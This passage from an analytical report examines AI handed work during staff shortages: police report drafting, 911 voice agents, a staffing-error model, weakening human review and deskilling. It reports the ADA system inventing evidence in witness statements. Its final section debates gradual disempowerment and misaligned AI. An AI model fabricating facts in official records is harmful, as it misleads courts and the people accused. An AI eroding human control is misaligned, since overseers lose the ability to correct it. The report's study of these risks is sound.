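The trial covered one department over a short period, and its officers were new to the software. The records system also counted interruptions as writing time, such as when a call took an officer away from an open report. Random assignment should have spread interruptions fairly evenly between the groups, but they still made a small time saving harder to detect. Adams told KQED not to give a single study too much weight.

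### Why officers feel faster

Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the officers after the trial (*Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025). Of those who had used Draft One, 48% reported saving time, but their opinions of its speed and usefulness did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group, who had not used it. The favorable answers may therefore reflect what officers expected of the software as much as their experience with it. Supervisors also thought reports had improved.

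Barter gave Proof News another explanation, that there is "a lot less thinking to do", which feels like saving time. Easier work helps at the end of a long shift, but it does not put another officer on patrol. And if the thinking officers skip includes deciding which facts matter, the software is taking over judgment without relieving the shortage.

Claims of large time savings rely on weaker evidence. Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, a reduction of 65%. Axon has advertised a testimonial from the same department claiming 82%, which Adams suspected came from officers' own estimates. In the department's comparison, officers may have chosen the software for simpler incidents. The department may also have timed only the narrative, since Manchester's reports took an average of 55 minutes before the trial there.

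Axon replied that its figures reflect the experience of many agencies, and that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes on 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) gives nearly the same figure for a similar system, 21.93 minutes, based on what officers said they had saved. Axon may have multiplied an estimate like this by the number of reports, in which case the large number of reports would not make its total more reliable.

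The police department in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial in 2024. The deputy chief said the department had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them, according to EFF. Reviewing the drafts took time, and officers had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud.

### Later evidence on speed and accuracy

A British trial of different software found that it added work. Hertfordshire Constabulary used a system called ADA to write witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) estimated that ADA added 18.5 minutes per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift. The trial used an early version, and some of the extra time may have gone into more careful interviews.

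ADA also invented evidence. In one draft, it wrote that a man had "a known history of violence", which the witness had not mentioned. In another, it gave a time for a threat although the witness had given none. It invented details less often as the trial went on. In another case, an officer recorded that a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, but ADA wrote that he took the phone and disconnected the call. Experienced officers wrote better statements than ADA, but ADA helped officers who found writing difficult.

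Walley and Glasspoole-Bird questioned whether officers under time pressure would check such details, and warned that a short-staffed force might expect them to finish quickly and take the next case. A chief who counts on the software to cover vacant posts could therefore take away the time officers need to use it safely.

Adams and other researchers later tested the quality of Draft One's reports in a study summarized by the ACLU. They gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with AI, to 92 senior officers who averaged 22 years' experience in approving reports. The officers could not tell which reports involved AI. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

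The reviewers rated how accurate the reports seemed, so this result is a warning rather than a measured error rate. Because they rated five qualities, the chance that at least one would differ this much by luck alone could be as high as 19%. But they approved both kinds of report at the same rate, which suggests that supervisors may approve a report even when they doubt its accuracy.

### Objections and replies

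EFF's Matthew Guariglia fears that Draft One will make officers harder to cross-examine, because an officer caught in a lie could blame the AI. Ian White, a police captain in Campbell, California, replied that his department holds officers responsible for their reports and that anyone can check the video. His reply is convincing when the dispute is about who spoke first, but less so when it is about why an officer became suspicious, since no camera records that.

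The ACLU also objects that reading a draft can change an officer's memory. An officer could prevent this by writing down her own recollection first, but she would then lose much of the time she hoped to save.

Rebecca Baum, a prosecutor in San Mateo County, California, pointed out that body-camera audio leaves out injuries, signs of drunkenness and a witness's manner. She was particularly concerned about missing information that might show a person was innocent. Axon encourages officers to describe aloud what they see. An officer in East Palo Alto now tells colleagues within range of her microphone that a mirror is broken or a knife is bloody. This gives the software more information, but it also lets an officer shape the record during the incident. ACLU research describes officers shouting "stop resisting" at people who were complying. Axon's product designer called this a real concern but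 did not believe Draft One would make it worse.

Transcription errors may also affect some people more than others. The Federation of American Scientists warns that software transcribes accented speech and African American Vernacular English less reliably. Redfearn said Axon had shown his department a video in which the software correctly transcribed an officer with a strong southern accent, but an example chosen by the vendor is poor evidence of how well the software transcribes the people officers arrest. Axon says its own study found less biased language in AI-drafted reports, but Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) criticizes the lack of public test results, without which outsiders cannot judge the software.

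### California's disclosure law

California's SB 524 became law on October 10, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. If an officer uses AI to write a report, the report must name the program and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign the report to verify that the facts are correct.

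The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. This addresses the problem King County's prosecutors described. A defense lawyer who obtains both versions could find out whether an invented detail came from the software or the officer, and a department could identify officers who sign drafts without changing them. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's official statement, so a lawyer could not simply present every difference as a contradiction in the officer's account.

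These requirements make errors easier to trace but do not set a safety threshold. A department can comply without measuring how often its AI drafts contain made-up facts, and an officer may leave a draft unchanged because it is accurate or because they did not read it. In other states, prosecutors have made some of the rules. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardize cases and was preparing a policy in October 2026.

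### AI on the non-emergency line

911 call centers are also short-staffed. Two American associations in the field estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of the centers' jobs were vacant between 2019 and 2022. The same staff often answer a separate number for noise complaints, parking problems and lost property, so a long complaint can delay an emergency call. By August 2025, more than a dozen centers were using a voice agent from the startup Aurelian to take non-emergency calls. The agent collects details and transfers the caller to a person if it detects an emergency.

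The agent exercises some judgment, since a caller who complains about shouting next door may be describing an assault. If the agent completes the call itself, a dispatcher may never hear what the caller said. No independent study seems to have measured how often such agents miss an emergency.

Suppose a center receives 300 non-emergency calls a day, three of them are actually emergencies, and the agent misses 2% of those three. It would miss one emergency about every 17 days, or one in every 5,000 calls. A supervisor who listened to 20 random calls a day would take 250 days on average to find one. The agent could still be safer than leaving those callers on hold, but the center would see shorter waits on the first day and would probably find the missed emergencies much later. To find them sooner, it would have to make test calls or check whether police or ambulances were later sent to the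 same addresses.

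## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases. Its fourth column gives each machine's place on the ladder of handover.

| Case | Source of the shortage | Judgment moved | Rung | Evidence beforehand | Who can overrule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American farms | End of the bracero program | Whether a fruit is ripe | Acts alone | Machines on sale for years | The grower | Fast adoption where a machine existed |
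| US Navy ships | The Navy's own cuts | Whether a light is worth reporting | Informs | Studies for some cuts, none for the lower crew requirements | Bridge officers | Crews partly restored from 2010 |
| Airline cockpits | Disputed | Cross-checking a pilot's decisions | Undecided | Not enough to show equal safety | The pilot flying alone | Regulator postponed its decision |
| Air traffic planning | Budgets and training | Which flights to reroute | Filters, recommends | No public test results | Planners and local managers | National use after 50 days |
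| Korean border | Falling births | Which alarms are people | Filters | Failed trials | Soldiers and commanders | Purchase delayed |
| Ukrainian drones | War and desertion | Final steering, rarely the choice of target | Acts unless stopped, acts alone | Mostly combat use | The pilot, while the link works | Wide use of guidance software |
| American hospitals | Disputed, partly working conditions | How many nurses to roster, whom to see first | Filters, recommends | Weak for staffing scores, better for sepsis alerts | Nurses and managers, with exceptions | Wide use, mixed results |
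| Japanese care homes | Aging and limited pay | Whether to look in at night | Filters | Pilots and a trial in each home | The night worker | Nine homes used the option |
| Police reports | Vacancies, now easing | Which facts to include | Recommends | No published trial at launch | The officer and a supervisor | Rapid spread, no time saved in a randomized trial |

In most of these cases, a person keeps the formal power to overrule the machine, so a rule that only required a human to make the final decision would prohibit few of them. Employers or their funders also helped cause most of the shortages, and even South Korea's government added to its shortage by shortening military service.

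The severity of a labor shortage does not by itself determine how much evidence precedes the use of AI. Ukraine has the worst shortage and relies most on trials in combat. South Korea's army also has a severe and lasting shortage, but the country's procurement agency twice rejected every bidder. American police departments were short of about one officer in twelve, and some began using AI to draft reports before anyone had published a trial.

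### A model of 1,000 decisions

A simple model with invented numbers can separate the benefit of a machine from the harm of the staff cuts that may follow. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases to decide each day. Its staff get 2% of their cases wrong, and a machine gets 6% wrong. Cases left undecided go wrong 10% of the time.

With enough people for all 1,000 decisions, the agency should expect 20 failures a day. If it has people for only 700, it should expect 14 failures from those and another 30 from the 300 neglected decisions, for a total of 44. Giving the neglected decisions to the machine reduces their failures from 30 to 18 and the total to 32. The machine fails three times as often per decision as a person, but using it prevents 12 of the 24 failures that the shortage added.

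Now suppose the agency sees that the machine works well enough and lets its staff shrink until they can make only 400 decisions. The staff cause 8 failures and the machine causes 36, so the total is 44 again. The agency can truthfully claim to be as safe as it was during the shortage, but it has given up the whole safety gain in exchange for a smaller payroll.

The agency could instead keep its 700 people and have them review the machine's work. If a review takes a quarter as long as a decision, 400 reviews take as much time as 100 decisions, so the staff can decide 600 cases themselves and review the machine's decisions in the other 400.

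| Arrangement | Decided by people | Decided by the machine | Left alone | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staffing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Shortage, no machine | 700 | 0 | 300 | 44 |
| Machine takes the overflow | 700 | 300 | 0 | 32 |
| Staff then cut to 400 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 44 |
| Staff of 700, review halves machine errors | 600 | 400 | 0 | 24 |
| Staff of 700, review catches nothing | 600 | 400 | 0 | 36 |

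A review that catches no errors is worse than no review, because people could have used the time to decide 100 more cases themselves. To be worth the time, a review has to catch more than one in six of the machine's errors. This threshold depends only on the two error rates and the time a review takes, not on the number of staff. But with staff for only 400 decisions, a review that halves the machine's errors would reduce total errors to 28, fewer than with staff for 700 decisions and no review.

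The result also depends heavily on what happens to neglected cases. If neglected cases do no harm, as with cancelled flights, the shortage alone causes 14 failures instead of 44, and using the machine raises the total to 32. EASA's caution and Ukraine's haste can both be reasonable responses to a shortage, because an undefended trench is much more dangerous than a cancelled flight.

The model assumes that all failures are equally serious and that people and the machine get equally difficult cases. It also leaves out faults that affect many cases at once. A tired nurse may misjudge one patient, but software that misjudges a certain kind of patient will do so on every ward that uses it.

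### Four ways a threshold moves

An institution can lower its safety threshold by changing what it compares an AI system with, rewriting the staffing standard, reducing review, or using the system before testing it.

A machine that fails a safety comparison can pass under the same rule if it is compared with something worse. In the model, the machine's 6% error rate is too high compared with a person's 2%, but acceptable compared with the 10% for neglected cases. Supporters of AI nurses for remote areas, voice agents on police non-emergency lines and guidance software for Ukrainian drones all compare the machine with a poor alternative or with nobody. EASA and Japan's health ministry resist this by always comparing the machine with normal staffing. A fixed comparison can also be too strict, since an agency in the model that always required a 2% error rate would reject a machine that cuts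 the agency's failures from 44 to 32.

Lowering a staffing standard makes a shortage smaller on paper, as happened in the US Navy and the FAA. Hospital software can have the same effect by accident. The people who do the work may have little say in the change. AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* reports that the controllers' union, which helped develop the FAA's earlier target, said it had no part in the new plan. Japan lowered its standard more openly and attached conditions. California's nurse-to-patient ratios and Europe's two-pilot rule are harder to lower because employers do not control them.

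Human review can become less thorough without anyone deciding that it should. Ukrainian pilots controlling several bombers, nurses on short-staffed wards and police officers signing AI-drafted reports may have too little time to judge what the systems give them. South Korea's army could face the same problem if it cuts its response teams too early. None of the cases has a complete safeguard against this, but Boulder's planned audits comparing police reports with video would at least reveal it, as would the yearly measurements Japan requires of its care homes.

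Police report software and many of Ukraine's drones were tested during or after use rather than before, and the FAA extended SMART nationally without publishing test results. South Korea and EASA resisted the pressure, and some institutions did so even though no regulator forced them to. UC Davis Health tested a chest sensor before rejecting it, and Manchester's police department ran a randomized trial of Draft One despite a shortage of officers, so a shortage doesn't make advance testing impossible.

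The institutions that resisted the pressure often had someone other than the employer who could refuse, and a requirement set before the results came in. For example, South Korea's bidders faced a fixed limit on false alarms, and Airbus could not choose its own comparator. By contrast, a Navy headquarters office could tell the analysts to require fewer sailors, and the FAA is the employer, the buyer and the regulator at once. Nine cases not chosen at random cannot prove that separation of powers makes the difference, but it explains this pattern better than the severity of the shortage does.

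### Scarcity and its rivals

Cost-cutting is the hardest rival explanation to separate from scarcity, because scarcity pushes employers to automate partly by making labor expensive. An employer that cannot find people will usually keep advertising its vacant posts and use machines for work nobody is doing, whereas one that mainly wants to save money will abolish the posts. By this test, cost is a better explanation than scarcity for the Navy's smaller crews, and probably for the reported layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center. Ukraine's army is still recruiting as many people as it can, which points to scarcity. The FAA fits both explanations, since it is hiring as fast as it can train people but has also lowered its target.

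AI vendors have a reason to describe any market as short of workers. The main example in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) is Siemens, which told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that industrial AI could help with a manufacturing labor shortage of more than 400,000 open jobs. The month before, 7.6 million people in the country were unemployed. Rohde accepts that a sector can lack workers while the wider labor market is weak, but warns that companies can use the same argument to justify replacing workers who are not scarce. Filling all those jobs would have taken about one in 19 unemployed people, so the shortage must have been one of skills, location or terms of employment. Better training or pay might also have relieved it.

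If vendors were the main cause, adoption would follow sales campaigns and contract renewals more closely than vacancies. Kennewick's police department fits that pattern, and the fully staffed department in Portage also used Draft One, so a shortage isn't necessary for adoption. But a sales pitch about vacancies is probably more persuasive to a chief who has vacancies to fill, and in that case the vendor and the shortage both contribute.

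Jamming is a serious rival only in Ukraine, and even there it does not explain giving one pilot several bombers.

Better technology would explain a handover if the machine met the standard that the institution had always applied. The Korean sensors and the one-pilot cockpit did not meet that standard, and Draft One did not meet it in Manchester's trial. Technology was also not enough by itself on California's tomato farms, where few growers bought harvesting machines until the braceros left. But AI systems are improving, and a product that failed in 2025 may pass the same test in 2027, so technical progress could explain future handovers better than it explains past ones.

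To isolate the effect of scarcity, researchers would need institutions that considered the same machine at the same time but differed in staffing for reasons unrelated to the machine. American police departments come fairly close. Some probably lost many officers shortly before Draft One's launch because a large group had reached pension age. Researchers could compare these departments with others of similar size, budget and crime rates, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates to predict aging.

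To find out whether scarcity lowers the safety threshold, researchers would need to ask whether each department ran a trial, how many drafts it compared with video, and what error rate it was willing to accept. If they found only that departments with more retirements bought the software more often, that would show that scarcity encourages adoption, but not that it lowers the threshold. The FAA could run a simpler check on oversight if it records refusals. If facilities with fewer controllers rejected fewer of SMART's recommendations of similar quality, that would be evidence that a shortage weakens review.

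### When refusing costs lives

The strongest argument for handover is that refusing to use a machine can also kill people. In the model, an agency that leaves the machine off during a 90-day trial accepts 12 avoidable failures a day, or 1,080 in total. If those failures are deaths, whoever insists on the trial should have to justify them, just as whoever skips a trial should have to justify the machine's mistakes. Research on nurse staffing suggests that neglect kills hospital patients, and Ukrainian soldiers die holding positions that a robot might have held.

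But nobody knows the machine's error rate until someone measures it. If it gets 14% of the neglected cases wrong instead of 6%, it adds 12 failures a day instead of preventing 12. The agency could usually tell these rates apart with a one-day trial, because among 300 cases it should expect 18 errors at the lower rate and 42 at the higher one.

How long a trial needs to be depends largely on how quickly errors come to light. People notice a drone's miss much sooner than a bad patient ranking or an incomplete police report. An agency can also run the AI system in the background and compare its answers with people's decisions, which exposes nobody to its mistakes. The urgency of saving lives is a good reason to keep a trial short, but seldom to skip it.

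The argument also holds only if people could not have handled the neglected cases. If the agency could hire enough staff to handle 300 decisions at a reasonable wage, the fair comparison is with 20 failures, not 44. Hiring may take years, though, so the machine could still be the right choice in the meantime.

The agency also has to test the machine on the cases staff will give it, because they may keep the familiar ones and leave it the unusual ones. If its error rate on the unusual cases is 12%, total errors rise to 50, which is more than the agency would have without the machine.

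Finally, the agency must keep the staff it has. The safety gain in the model disappears once the staff can make only 400 decisions. A hospital or an army that uses the shortage to justify using a machine should therefore be willing to promise a minimum number of staff and to review the arrangement when the shortage ends. Japan's care homes have such a minimum, because they may not go below the staffing level they tested.

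### Drift toward the limits of safe operation

The danger of a later staff cut is an example of a wider problem that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes people as working within three boundaries. The organization fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers try to avoid financial failure and workers try to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary.

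One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for passengers, cargo, schedules and docking had each tried to work more efficiently, and none could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that if the final mistake had not caused the accident, another probably would have.

Having several safeguards can hide this drift. If one fails while the others hold, nothing visible happens, so people may stop maintaining it. This is a reason not to be very reassured by how many offices check SMART's recommendations.

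A shortage could speed up the drift even without budget pressure. When fewer people do the same work, each is closer to an unacceptable workload and has more reason to take shortcuts. Rasmussen did not test this, and the evidence for the theory as a whole is limited. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which indicates that the theory is coherent but does not show how often real organizations behave this way. Accident studies also leave out organizations that noticed the drift and turned back, as the US Navy partly did.

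Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people adapt and use up the extra margin. Safety campaigns help only while they continue. He preferred to make the limits visible and let people practice working near them. In the model, that would mean publishing the number 400 before the machine arrives, so that everyone would know at what staffing level the agency had used up the machine's benefit.

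### Whether human oversight works

An institution is unlikely to reverse a bad handover unless somebody notices the machine's mistakes. Many governments assign this job to the person who receives the machine's recommendations. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who approved its output.

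Staff shortages make Green's objection stronger. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports his point that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. In the model, a reviewer too rushed to catch even one error in six makes the agency less safe than it would be without review, and gives it someone to blame.

Oversight sometimes works. The Nevada nurse who refused to act on a sepsis alert may well have prevented serious harm, and the clinicians who judged fictional cases rejected half of the deliberately wrong recommendations. If reviewers did as well in practice, they would reduce the model's failures to 24. An agency therefore has to measure whether a review is worth the time for each task and workload. It can do this by planting realistic errors and counting how many its reviewers catch on an ordinary shift.

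Green proposes something similar for institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be slow, which is a serious drawback when people are dying of neglect. But it would put the burden of proof on the agency, as EASA puts it on Airbus, instead of on a nurse or police officer at the end of a long shift.

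### Do people lose the skill?

Reversing a handover also requires people who can still do the work. A Polish study published in 2025 seemed to show that experienced doctors can lose some of their skill within months. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how the study's four centers introduced software that points out possible growths on the video during a bowel examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of these. In the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software.

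The study did not assign doctors or time periods at random, and its critics have a plausible alternative explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The doctors may have been more hurried or tired. In that case, the study measured the effect of a shortage of doctors rather than a loss of skill. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

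A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software.

| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
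| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After its removal, their results did not differ significantly from their starting level, once the researchers accounted for differences between patients. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are less certain. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed in any phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study of such software as reassuring. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

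Doctors who use such software for a few months therefore seem to lose little skill, if any. These studies cannot show what would happen after ten years, or to doctors who never learned to work without the software. They also followed the same doctors throughout, whereas an institution that hands over work during a shortage may not replace people who leave.

Rohde calls the resulting problem *capability debt*. The organization keeps producing as much as before, but it has fewer people who can review the work or train beginners, and the harm appears only later. The paper is a theoretical synthesis that draws mostly on software engineering, so it does not establish how common the problem is elsewhere. But the mechanism is easy to see in the model. If the agency switches off its machine while it still has staff for 700 decisions, daily failures rise from 32 to 44. If it has let its staff shrink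 until they can handle only 400, failures rise from 44 to 68, well above the level that led it to buy the machine.

Rebuilding the staff could then take years. If the agency can train enough people each year to handle 50 more decisions a day, going from 400 decisions a day back to 700 takes six years. Lost positions may therefore be a bigger obstacle to reversing a handover than lost skill. Anchorage's police could drop Draft One after three months because they still had officers who wrote reports. The US Navy began restoring its crews in 2010 but still had thousands of empty posts at sea in 2026.

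### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers fear that many small handovers could add up to a loss of human control over society, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes the argument that AI would replace people step by step in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden seizure of power. Institutions that no longer depended on people would slowly stop serving people's interests, and the process would be effectively irreversible.

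*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that transfers of decisions could each be reasonable but together weaken people's ability to challenge decisions. It distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic means of regaining it, and only the loss of both would count as permanent disempowerment. None of the nine cases comes close to that, because governments, courts, unions or managers could still withdraw each system, although withdrawal would be expensive in some cases.

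Labor scarcity is also an odd starting point for disempowerment, because scarce workers have more influence than plentiful ones. The FAA paid controllers to postpone retirement, and Ukraine raised infantry pay. A machine that relieves the shortage can reduce this influence. If software could run a ward safely during a strike, nurses would find it harder to win better staffing by threatening to strike. Nurses would be worse off, and possibly patients too, but humanity would still be very far from losing control.

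Jedlička objects that the argument includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that could stop it. People notice what is happening, interpret it and organize against it, as they did in several of the cases. For example, a deputies' union helped defeat an AI contract in Arizona, and prosecutors in Washington State refused reports with AI-written narratives. But opposition does not always succeed. The FAA extended SMART nationwide a month after lawmakers asked for a pause.

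*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes itself as very rough, raises different objections. It argues that the most convincing versions of the danger involve either *misaligned* AI, which pursues goals other than those people intended, or a small group gaining power over everyone else. If AI were aligned and more competent than people, the essay argues, handing decisions to it could be very good, and refusing could be a grave mistake. It also argues that people could respond to gradual problems as they emerged, perhaps with AI's help.

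The cases give some support to responding later, but the response can be slow. Auditors criticized the Navy's new crew assumptions in 2005, and the Navy began restoring crews five years later. People have time to react to a slowly developing problem only if somebody is measuring it, and measurement may be one of the first things a short-staffed institution neglects.

Defenders of the argument reply that alignment may not be enough, because an institution's AI would serve the institution and not necessarily the people it is supposed to help. On a smaller scale, today's hospital staffing software could follow its managers' instructions perfectly and still leave a ward with too few nurses, if the managers had told it to staff only for the patients already there.
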